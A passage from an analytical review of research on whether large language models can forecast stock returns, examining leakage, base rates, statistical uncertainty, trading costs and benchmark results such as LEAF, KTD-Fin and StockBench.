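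If the 110 outcomes were independent, the margin of error would be ±9.3 percentage points, which is wider than GPT-5's 7-point lead over a coin flip at five days. But all 110 stocks went through the same market week. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they are equivalent to about five independent forecasts, and the margin is ±45 points. The correlation may be lower because the stocks come from 11 sectors, but even at 0.1 they are equivalent to only nine independent forecasts, with a margin of ±32 points. At nine independent forecasts a week, confirming a true hit rate of 53% would take more than two years.

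Market movements in those two weeks may explain many of the results in the table. The S&P 500 was almost 2% higher after three trading days, about level after five, and 2–3% lower after ten. A model that mostly forecast rises would have done well at three days and badly at ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the two best hit rates at three days and tied for the worst at ten. The researchers don't report how many stocks rose or how often each model forecast a rise, so this explanation is a guess.

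They also added news to the prompts, along with fake news that DeepSeek-V3.2 had made by altering real articles. Real news reduced the average price error at three days from 2.35% to 2.15% but raised it at five days from 2.80% to 2.94%. At ten days, real news raised the error more than fake news did (to 5.56%, against 5.24%). The researchers suggest that the models gradually learn to discount exaggerated stories. However, the models got no feedback between horizons, and noise from a single two-week period is a simpler explanation.

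### How LEAF checks its news

In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) replayed dates on a larger scale, with 16 models. Their benchmark covers the stocks of 30 large and 40 mid-sized companies, as well as weather, electricity demand, commodities, and political and economic events. Most of the work went into finding news without using information from after the forecast date.

An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro searches Google for everything that influenced a stock on a given day, from company announcements to interest-rate news. It searches several times, with its earlier finds in the prompt so that it doesn't repeat them. Two more agents, one built on Gemini and one on Claude, then separately judge whether each event is true and when the latest detail in its description became public. An event stays only if both agree. These checks removed 42% of the events for large companies and 52%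 for mid-sized ones.

A description with an early date can still contain later facts, so it is important to check the latest detail it mentions. One question, with a forecast date of 17 June 2025, was which leader would be the first to leave office that year. The search returned an item dated 13 June that mentioned the Japanese prime minister's resignation in September. A model gave the correct answer a probability of 92% with that item in the prompt and 0% without it.

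Tan and colleagues hired 47 specialists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to audit 500 events, 100 from each of five fields. With the original search dates, 43 events (8.6%) contained information from after their date. After the check, 8 (1.6%) did. None of the eight was a stock event, although one described US export licences for Nvidia and AMD chips as already granted 24 days before the government issued them. Because the audit covered only 100 stock events, their true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%.

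The leak rate per forecast can be much higher than the rate per event, because each prompt contains many events. After the check, about five or six events remain per large company per day. If leaks were equally common everywhere, about 8% of forecasts would include a leaking event from the last day, compared with 39% using the original dates. The last day matters most because five of the eight remaining leaks were only one day early. Tan and colleagues consider a one-day slip negligible at horizons of three and seven days, but they tested the direction of large stocks at one and two days, where such a slip could reveal the outcome. Wang found that these slips are easy to overlook, because a look-ahead check on fixed days missed every one-day leak in the trading benchmark.

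The audit also can't detect leakage through search rankings, which may have affected the Nasdaq-100 study. Even if every event were true and correctly dated, the selection of events could still contain hints about what happened later.

The specialists also judged the agent's explanations of why each event would affect its target. They accepted only 17% overall and 14% in finance, mostly because the agent assumed unsupported links. Tan and colleagues left these explanations out of the forecasting prompts.

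### Before and after the cutoff

Tan and colleagues also measured how much testing on older dates inflates accuracy. They gave two models price histories without news and asked whether each stock would go up, go down or stay about the same. The older dates run from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and the newer ones from October 2025 to April 2026.

| Horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro, older dates | Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer dates | Claude Opus 4.6, older dates | Claude Opus 4.6, newer dates |
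|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 66.9% | 37.3% | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| 2 days | 73.1% | 41.3% | 47.3% | 38.0% |
| 3 months | 86.9% | 40.8% | 74.7% | 34.9% |
| 6 months | 92.4% | 46.0% | 83.0% | 42.2% |

The reported average relative gain on the older dates is 147%. It covers 16 comparisons, including a version with five possible answers, and two of the 16 account for half of it. In the more extreme of the two, Claude's accuracy was 68.4% on the older dates and 7.9% on the newer ones, which is a relative gain of 770% because the divisor is so small. The median gain is about 99%.

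The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. At one day, it was 30 points for Gemini and 7 for Claude, so the effect of recall depends heavily on the model. At three and six months, the market may explain part of the difference, because many of these mid-sized companies' shares rose strongly in 2023 and a model that often forecast rises would have benefited. But a rising market can't explain how Gemini got two thirds of one-day moves right.

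### Why 40% can match a coin flip

For large companies, "up" means a gain of more than 0.5%, "down" means a loss of more than 0.5%, and "neutral" means anything in between. For mid-sized companies, the threshold is 5%. The table shows accuracy on dates after the training cutoff, first without news and then with it.

| Model | 1 day, large | 2 days, large | 3 months, mid-sized | 6 months, mid-sized |
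|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7 → 40.9% | 42.3 → 44.9% | 33.8 → 35.9% | 40.2 → 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.1 → 39.0% | 43.3 → 46.2% | 32.9 → 35.0% | 34.2 → 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.7 → 44.1% | 40.1 → 44.3% | 37.2 → 37.2% | 34.6 → 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.7 → 38.9% | 44.0 → 45.7% | 41.5 → 42.3% | 54.7 → 59.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 38.8 → 41.1% | 39.6 → 42.3% | 14.1 → 20.5% | 6.4 → 26.9% |
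| Average of all 16 | 36.0 → 39.7% | 38.2 → 41.9% | 25.8 → 30.3% | 24.2 → 34.5% |

An accuracy of 40% to 46% is above the 33.3% expected from random guessing among the three possible answers, "up", "down" and "neutral". Flipping a coin between "up" and "down" gets half of the non-neutral cases right and all the neutral ones wrong. For large companies, 18.1% of the outcomes were neutral, so this strategy scores 41%.

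Among large companies, 41.8% of outcomes were falls and 40.2% were rises, so always answering "down" would be right 41.8% of the time. The average model with news scored slightly lower at one day, 39.7%. Tan and colleagues instead compare accuracy with 33.3%, which is much easier to beat. The comparison with 41.8% is approximate because they give one set of outcome percentages for all horizons.

Three-way accuracy can't be converted into an ordinary hit rate without knowing how often a model answers "neutral". If the average model never did, its 39.7% accuracy would mean that it got the direction right in 48% of the non-neutral cases. If it answered "neutral" at random a fifth of the time, the same accuracy would mean that it was right in 55% of the non-neutral cases for which it predicted a direction.

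The higher accuracy at two days probably reflects fewer neutral outcomes, because prices move further in two days, rather than easier forecasting. If the 18.1% neutral share describes one-day moves, the share at two days would be about 13%, and guessing by coin flip would score 43.6%, more than the average model.

News raised the average accuracy by nearly four points at both short horizons, but this gain too may have little to do with forecasting skill. For the five-answer version, Tan and colleagues report how often some models gave each answer for mid-sized companies. With news, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of "neutral" answers fell from 40% to 22%. Only 9% of the outcomes were neutral, so a model that guessed the direction at random would gain about 6.5 points from this change alone. Gemini's actual gains were 2 points at three months and 9 at six.

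The reported margins of error of about ±2.6 points at the short horizons treat all 1,410 forecasts as independent, but the forecasts cover 30 stocks on 47 dates. If the correlation between stocks were 0.2, the margin would be about ±6.7 points. The evidence at the long horizons is weaker still, because each has 234 forecasts, about as many as six monthly dates would give, and most of the forecast periods overlap.

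### Accuracy and confidence

A model can be useful without being right about every stock if it can identify its more reliable forecasts. For each date, Tan and colleagues had the model compare all the stocks in a group and sort them into five levels by how predictable they seemed. This table gives the three-way accuracy at each level for large companies, with news included.

| Confidence level | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 day | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2 days | Claude Opus 4.6, 1 day | Claude Opus 4.6, 2 days |
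|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 35.3% | 42.2% | 34.0% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 39.0% | 42.6% | 40.2% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 43.7% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| 5 (highest) | 52.2% | 52.5% | 42.9% | 48.9% |

The reported correlation between Gemini's confidence and its accuracy at one day is 0.97, but it is based on only the five averages in the column. With so few points, even a strong correlation can arise by chance. Without news, confidence had no such link with accuracy at the short horizons.

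Part of the pattern may come from volatility. A model will probably be most confident about stocks with major news, and those stocks move more. If a stock's daily moves have a standard deviation of 4%, only about 10% of its outcomes are neutral, and the coin-flipper's score rises to 45%. Gemini's 52.2% is still well above that. A test that counts only rises and falls would show how much of the difference is skill.

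Forecasts collected in real time give the idea some support. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had an LLM search the web and score every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, each day from April 2025. The 20 highest-ranked stocks returned more than their exposure to known factors would explain, but the advantage faded quickly down the ranking. The lowest-ranked stocks did about as well as the market.

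### Forecasting the price itself

For stocks at three and seven days, LEAF tests forecasts of daily closing prices rather than direction. Repeating the last known price beat every model, including the two specialised forecasting models, TimesFM and Chronos-2. The repeated price had an average error of 2.54% at three days and 3.62% at seven, while the best LLM results were 2.61% and 3.75%.

The prompt made this result more likely. Tan and colleagues instructed the models not to repeat the last closing price, so that a model couldn't score well by copying the baseline, but the instruction also forces a model with no useful information to forecast a move.

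A model can also have some skill at forecasting direction and still lose on price error. Let ρ be the correlation between the forecast and actual moves, and k the ratio of their standard deviations. If both average zero, the mean squared error relative to forecasting no change is

1 + k² − 2kρ

Under squared error, a forecast beats "no change" only if the ratio of forecast to actual move size is less than twice the correlation between forecast and actual moves. With a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a hit rate of 51.6%, forecast moves must be less than a tenth as large as actual ones. For a stock that typically moves 4% in a week, that means forecasts of under 0.4%. LEAF uses absolute errors, but the same problem applies. The result therefore shows that the models forecast larger moves than their information justified, not that they had the direction wrong.

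### Ten months of forecasts for the IBEX 35

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) collected forecasts in real time. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity (a search service that uses LLMs) to score the 35 companies in Spain's main index, the IBEX 35. Each forecast covered one month and counted as correct if the stock beat or trailed the index as predicted.

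The study used three kinds of prompt. The plain one asked which stocks would outperform and left the method to the model. The structured one prescribed 12 measures, such as price to earnings and recent news sentiment, with a weight for each. In the supervised version, a person reviewed the answers to the structured prompt and had the model correct its mistakes.

| Model | Plain | Structured | Supervised |
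|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.9% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek | 54.9% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini | 54.6% | 57.1% | 58.6% |
| Perplexity | 55.1% | 60.9% | 60.6% |
| Average | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Each figure for a single model comes from 350 forecasts, which gives a margin of error of ±5.2 points if the forecasts are independent. The monthly results suggest they are not. With the structured prompt, ChatGPT's monthly accuracy ranged from 34.3% to 71.4%, a gap of 37 points, while independent forecasts would typically produce a gap of about 26 points over ten months. This suggests a margin of roughly ±7 points, wide enough to cover every difference in the table.

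The paper compares these results with 50%, the expected accuracy of random guessing, but the base rate may be higher. Large companies have more weight in the IBEX 35, so a few big winners can lift the index's return above that of most of its members. Spain's largest banks rose much faster than the index in 2025. If 55% of the stocks trailed the index in a typical month, always predicting that a stock would trail would match the accuracy of the plain prompts. The paper doesn't report what share of the stocks trailed.

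Recording forecasts in advance removes look-ahead leakage only if every forecast is complete before trading starts. The plain and structured forecasts were, but review of the supervised forecasts could continue after the first trading day, when the portfolios were assumed to start. The models had instructions to use only earlier information, but the reviewer could have seen how prices had moved since. Any leak was probably small, because supervision didn't raise the average hit rate.

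Live web access also caused errors that a prepared data set would have avoided. One model analysed Amadeus, the Spanish travel technology company, using the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company. Others combined a 2025 profit with a 2024 share price, or treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found fewer such errors in later model versions, and warn that ten months is a short test. Because the versions kept changing, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

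### Hit rates near 80%

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, report much higher hit rates. Their models forecast the return of an S&P 500 stock and can look up prices, indicators and news from before the decision date. The 396 test cases run from May 2025 to June 2026 and cover eight horizons between 1 and 126 trading days. The paper gives no separate result for the five-day horizon, which has 66 cases.

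The researchers also trained two smaller models, based on the open Qwen3 family, on examples from before 2024. On the main score, a forecast gets zero if the direction is wrong and up to 100 if it is right, depending on how close it was to the actual size of the move. For example, a forecast of +3% for a stock that gains 5% scores 75.

| Model | Hit rate, selected cases | Score, last period, selected cases | Score, last period, all cases |
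|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4% | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2% | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 78.3% | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| Momentum rule | 60.0% | 42.5 | 28.3 |

The hit rates are high because the researchers used the outcomes to choose the cases. They kept a case only if the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. If a company had good news and its stock then fell, they would probably have dropped it. For the last period, March to June 2026, they kept 130 of 412 candidates. A forecaster can't make this selection in advance, so the 80% hit rate is weak evidence of accuracy on an ordinary list of stocks.

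On all 412 candidates, every score fell, and the three commercial models did worse than a simple momentum rule. Guo and colleagues don't give hit rates for this larger set. They did shuffle their smaller trained model's forecasts among selected cases with the same horizon, which removes any link between a forecast and its stock, and the shuffled forecasts still scored 28.3. None of the commercial models scored higher than that on the full set, so there is no sign that they could forecast the outcomes. The larger trained model's 35.2 is more promising.

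Recall of training data probably raised the commercial models' scores in the earlier periods. All three models came out between June and August 2026, after most of the test dates. Their scores fell by 15 to 45 points between the first period and the last, while the momentum rule's score stayed near 42. GLM-5.3 averaged about 64 over the first two periods and scored 28 in the last. The trained models started from a model version released before the first test date, and their scores fell by only two or three points.

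The way the return is defined may also make the task easier. Guo and colleagues measure it between the volume-weighted average prices of two days, but the model makes its forecast after the first day's close. Part of the return is therefore already known, as it would have been in the Nasdaq-100 study with weekly averages. If the price moves at random during trading hours and never jumps overnight, this information alone would give a hit rate of 75% for one-day forecasts and 59% for five-day forecasts. If 40% of the variation happens overnight, the figures are about 67% and 57%. The momentum rule may also have benefited.

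The commercial models forecast gains in about 70% of cases, although only 51% of the stocks rose. This is consistent with the small number of Sell calls in Zhang's record. After training, the share of gain forecasts fell to about 54%.

The training experiments also help answer a question the FinGPT study left open, which is whether a model learns less from explanations written with knowledge of the outcome. On validation cases, a model trained on such explanations scored 38.1, while one trained on correct forecasts from a teacher that didn't know the outcome scored 39.6. Training on the hindsight explanations raised the score to 42.4 once the researchers had removed those that contained future information or unreasonable arguments. Explanations written with hindsight can therefore be useful, but they need careful filtering.

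### Keeping a record over several years

Even forecasts that researchers log every day can contain dating errors. Zhang compared the prices in the record of Buy and Sell calls with another source and found that they were one trading day behind. An outage also meant that Claude's calls for the last two days had to be made later, from the inputs saved on those days. A one-day error matters little for 20-day returns but could be serious in a five-day test. The window would open too early, as in Kirtac and Germano's three-day test, and knowing only the first day's direction would give a hit rate of about 65%.

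None of these tests is a long series of weekly forecasts recorded in advance. Zhang and Zhang recommend testing over at least one full market cycle, with both rising and falling markets, which usually takes several years. Companies replace their models much sooner. A live test that long would therefore have to use a fixed procedure, such as giving the same prompt and data to whichever model is newest. Its hit rate would be an average over several generations of models.

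## From a hit rate to a profit

A high hit rate does not guarantee a profit, because profit also depends on trading costs and on how far prices move when the forecasts are right or wrong. The value of the forecasts depends on what the investor could have earned by holding the same stocks without them.

### The break-even hit rate

Suppose an investor buys a stock when a model forecasts a rise, bets against it when the model forecasts a fall, and closes the position a week later. The price moves by an average of m whether the forecast is right or wrong, and opening and closing the position (a round trip) costs c. With a hit rate of p, the average profit per trade is

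pm − (1 − p)m − c = (2p − 1)m − c

This is positive only if

p > 0.5 + c/(2m)

With an average weekly move of 3%, the hit rate must exceed 51.7% to make a profit if a round trip costs 0.10%, and 56.7% if it costs 0.40%. Shorter holding periods require a higher hit rate, because the cost stays the same while the price typically moves less. If daily moves are independent, the typical move grows with the square root of time, so 3% over a week corresponds to about 1.3% over a day and 6% over four weeks.

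| Holding period | Average move | Break-even, cost 0.10% | Break-even, cost 0.20% | Break-even, cost 0.40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.3% | 53.7% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| One week | 3% | 51.7% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Four weeks | 6% | 50.8% | 51.7% | 53.3% |

Trading costs include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of a large order on the price. For the smaller US companies in the Russell 2000, Zhang and Zhang estimate that thin trading adds a cost of about 0.2% on average, with a median of 0.1%. In their example, a strategy that earns 0.30% a day returns 113% in a year, but a daily cost of 0.10% cuts this to 65%.

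The best-supported signals have hit rates near or below break-even. Brini's forecasts from earnings calls correspond to a hit rate of 51.4% over five days, slightly too low to cover even a 0.10% round-trip trading cost if the average move is 3%.

An investor can save on trading costs by keeping a position open when the forecast stays the same. If the forecast changes in only half of all weeks, the average weekly cost halves, and the break-even rate at a cost of 0.20% drops from 53.3% to 51.7%. Following a model that almost always predicts a rise costs very little, but it earns about the same as holding the stocks.

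A forecaster needs a higher hit rate to beat holding the stock than to break even. If rises and falls are both of size m and the base rate of rises is b, holding earns (2b − 1)m a week. With a weekly trading cost of c, the forecaster's hit rate must exceed b + c/(2m). For a base rate of 53%, a 3% move and a cost of 0.10%, that threshold is 54.7%.

### Small gains and large losses

The formula assumes that right and wrong forecasts involve equally large moves. Suppose a model forecasts ten rises. Six are right and earn 1.5% each, or 9% in total. Four are wrong and lose 3% each, or 12% in total. The model was right 60% of the time, but the investor lost 3% before costs. This could happen with a stock that rises slightly in most weeks and falls sharply when the company reports bad results.

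If the average gain is W, the average loss is L and the cost per trade is c, the break-even hit rate is (L + c)/(W + L). In the example, where c is 0.10%, that rate is 68.9%. But a model that is right only 40% of the time makes money before costs if it gains 4% when right and loses 2% when wrong.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 LLMs manage portfolios of 15 large US stocks and cash in real time from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The portfolios run by OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gained value on 61.2% of days, but o3's returned 6.0% and DeepSeek-R1's returned 2.1%. The models also traded on Polymarket, where people bet on the outcomes of events. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 4 Scout both gained on 51.0% of days there, but Claude made 20.5% and Llama lost 16.1%.

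### Trading on tomorrow's front page

Profit also depends on the size of each bet. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes how 118 young adults trained in finance bet after seeing the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page, with the market prices blacked out. They were right 51.5% of the time. Each player started with $50, saw front pages for 15 days between 2008 and 2022, and could bet on the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds. They paid no trading costs and could bet up to 50 times their money.

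The players were right on 48.2% of their stock trades and 56.2% of their bond trades, but they traded stocks more often and with larger bets. On average they gained only 3.2%, and 16% of them lost everything. On about 30% of the days they traded, their bets exceeded 20 times their capital, so a 5% move against them would have wiped out their capital. Elm Wealth found no sign that players bet more when they were more likely to be right.

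The same trades with fixed, moderate bets of six times capital on stocks and eight times on bonds would have gained 10% on average, and nobody would have gone bust. These sizes come from the Kelly criterion, a rule that maximises long-run growth. Under this rule, the stake for a bet that either gains or loses a fraction σ should be (2p − 1)/σ of capital, where p is the hit rate. With a hit rate of 51.5% and weekly moves of 4%, this means putting 75% of capital in one stock. A round-trip cost of 0.10% reduces that to about 13%, because the cost takes up most of the expected gain.

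Elm Wealth also invited five experienced traders. They were right 63% of the time, and all five made money, with an average gain of 130%. They skipped about a third of the possible bets and bet heavily on others. Elm Wealth attributes their success mainly to how they sized their bets. But the sample is tiny, and all five bet on the same 30 market moves. They may also have remembered how markets reacted on some of those days, much as an LLM can recall outcomes from its training text.

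Skipping weak forecasts can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a model is right 52% of the time overall, but 58% of the time on its most confident fifth of forecasts and 50.5% on the rest. With a 3% average move and a 0.20% cost, trading on every forecast loses 0.08% per trade, while trading only on the confident fifth earns 0.28% per trade. This works only if the model can identify its better forecasts in advance. The LEAF tests gave limited support for this.

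### Separating skill from the market

A profitable method may have no forecasting skill, because most portfolios of stocks make money when the market rises. Alpha is the return that remains after subtracting what exposure to the market and other known factors would have earned. Suppose a portfolio gains 2% on a day when the average stock gains 1%. If it also holds many recent winners, and the strong performance of recent winners as a group explains another 0.6%, its alpha is 0.4%.

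Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Knowing to Doing* for ten LLM agents on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, ran from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each agent started with 1 million yuan and could trade every day but not bet on falling prices. It paid fees of 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell. The agents had only prices, trading volumes and indicators computed from them, with no news or company accounts.

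Much of the test period came before the models' training cutoffs, so the researchers used four levels of masking:

| Level | Stock names | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real |
| Stock-blind | Replaced by codes | Real |
| Date-blind | Real | Replaced by day numbers |
| Blinded | Replaced by codes | Replaced by day numbers |

In a check of the strictest level of masking, ten LLMs had to identify the stock and date in 200 masked cases. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days on the date, the best model got both right in only 1.5% of cases.

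Masking names and dates changed the reasons the models gave. With real names and dates, Step-3.5-Flash justified buying the chipmaker SMIC partly by citing a price jump on a specific day in October, although the model's input did not include that date. With codes, it cited only past returns, volatility and similar figures. The effect on profits was smaller and inconsistent. In ten test periods of about 43 trading days each, GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 did 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points better with real names and dates, while Step-3.5-Flash did 0.3 points worse.

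In the main test, all ten agents worked with masked names and dates. Zhu and colleagues split each day's return into three parts. The market part is the return common to all stocks, and the style part comes from holding more of certain types of stock, such as recent winners or volatile stocks. The rest is selection, which is their measure of alpha. The table also shows turnover, the total value of a year's purchases and sales as a multiple of the portfolio's value.

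| Agent | Total return | Market | Style | Selection | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
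| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

The three parts don't add up to the total return, probably because they are sums of daily returns averaged over several runs, while the total is a compounded return from the median run.

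Five of the ten agents beat the index, which returned 36.9%, but their gains came from the market and from investment style. Claude Opus 4.7's return from stock selection was close to zero, and the other nine agents' were negative. In Wang's tests on US stocks, the agents' profits also mostly followed the market.

The four agents with the worst selection returns also traded the most. At the trading costs KTD-Fin uses, an agent that trades 100 times its portfolio's value in a year pays about 10% of that value in costs, or more than 20% over the whole test. The researchers don't state whether they split returns before or after costs. If they split them after costs, heavy trading could explain a good part of the negative figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1.

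The split may also be too strict, because an agent that deliberately buys recent winners before they do well gets no credit for it under selection, though a single period can't show whether that was skill or luck. The agents also had no news, and the best evidence that LLMs have a small edge comes from tests that use news.

### Tests against buying and holding

Most trading benchmarks make a simpler comparison, against buying and holding the same stocks. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index between 3 March and 30 June 2025. Each model ran three times, and every day it received prices, recent news and, for stocks it chose to examine, fundamentals.

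Holding all 20 stocks in equal amounts returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, returning between 1.1% and 2.5%, although the abstract describes most models as struggling to beat this baseline. The largest lead over the baseline was about 2 points, only slightly more than the 1.7-point standard deviation in returns across runs of Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model.

StockBench also leaves out trading costs. The test lasted 82 trading days, or about 16 weeks. Replacing the whole portfolio once a week at a round-trip cost of 0.10% would have cost about 1.6% in total, roughly the average lead of the eight better models. Their actual costs would depend on how much they traded.

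The choice of period mattered even more. All the models trailed the baseline from January to April 2025, when prices were falling, and beat it from May to August, when prices were rising. A preference for stocks that move more than the market could produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test for that.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran a live benchmark from 1 August to 30 September 2025, with one decision a day on each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. They tested 20 agents, combining four agent designs with five LLMs. Their return formula does not include trading costs.

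| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents that beat holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | 5 of 20 |

The LLM agents beat buying and holding in only 23 of 80 cases, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that such agents can do so consistently. Sixteen of those wins were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell, where an agent could win by staying out of the market on enough days. One agent design also made exactly the same returns with all five LLMs, so the choice of model apparently didn't affect its trades.

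LiveTradeBench's stock results include no such baseline. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same dates, while the 21 models returned between 1.8% and 6.3%, averaging 3.6%. Yu, Li and You also replaced each day's portfolio with the one the model had chosen two days earlier. This made almost no difference in the stock market, so the models' latest decisions were apparently no better than their older ones.

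### Portfolios that chatbots recommend

Most people who ask a chatbot about stocks want a portfolio rather than a weekly forecast. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected portfolio recommendations every day from August 2025. They asked several LLMs, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for portfolios that would beat a market index over the next year, and also had them manage existing portfolios. They recorded each answer before the outcome was known.

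The recommended portfolios were heavily concentrated in a few technology companies. ChatGPT chose about 20 assets and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). Media attention was the main factor in the choices, and the chosen companies had nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company.

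According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *AI managed household portfolios*, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by a statistically significant 1.75 percentage points over six months. When Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, past return and book-to-market ratio (a company's accounting value divided by its market value), the advantage shrank to 0.64 points and was no longer significant. Most of the original advantage could therefore have come from holding more large, fast-growing stocks that had recently risen.

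The portfolios were also riskier than the index. Without instructions to limit risk, the LLMs chose stocks with an average beta of 1.6, which means that a 5% move in the market would typically come with an 8% move in the portfolio in the same direction. A lead of 1.75 points over the S&P 500 is small for a portfolio with that much exposure to the market.

Frequent trading also reduces profit. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which LLMs had two weeks to trade US technology stocks. They lost about a third of their money in total, and more than four fifths of the portfolios ended with a loss. The models traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions. Two weeks is far too short to judge their skill.

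### Signals that held up after costs

Some methods have made money after costs. In KTD-Fin, Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 ordinary machine-learning models trained on price data from before 2023. After the same trading costs as the LLM agents, 14 of them beat the index over the 27 months. The best returned 86.6%, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with at least 15.6% for every LLM agent. These models read no text, so they could not have memorized news about the test period.

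Their inputs were the same nine indicators that the researchers used to define style, so much of the gain probably came from style rather than from picking individual stocks. That return is still useful to an investor, though a cheap fund that buys recent winners or low-volatility stocks might provide much of it.

A longer holding period also helps. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk forecast Spanish stocks a month at a time, so an investor would pay for at most 12 round trips a year instead of 52. With a 6% average monthly move and a cost of 0.20%, the break-even hit rate is 51.7%, well below the 57.9% average for their structured prompts. They conclude that LLMs can beat the market with proper guidance and supervision, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true hit rate could be below break-even.

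Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline signal lasted longer, more than two and a half years, but only an investor with very low trading costs could have kept any of the profit. Like StockGPT's returns, the signal was strongest among small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

Even when a method beats the market after costs, it takes a long time to distinguish its lead from luck. The information ratio is the average yearly return above the index divided by the volatility of that difference. In KTD-Fin, the best machine-learning model had a ratio of 0.57 and the best LLM agent 0.48. Multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of years gives roughly how many standard errors the lead is above zero. At a ratio of 0.57, the lead takes almost 12 years to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. After 27 months, the best model's lead over the index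 was less than one standard error, even before adjusting for its being the best of 18.
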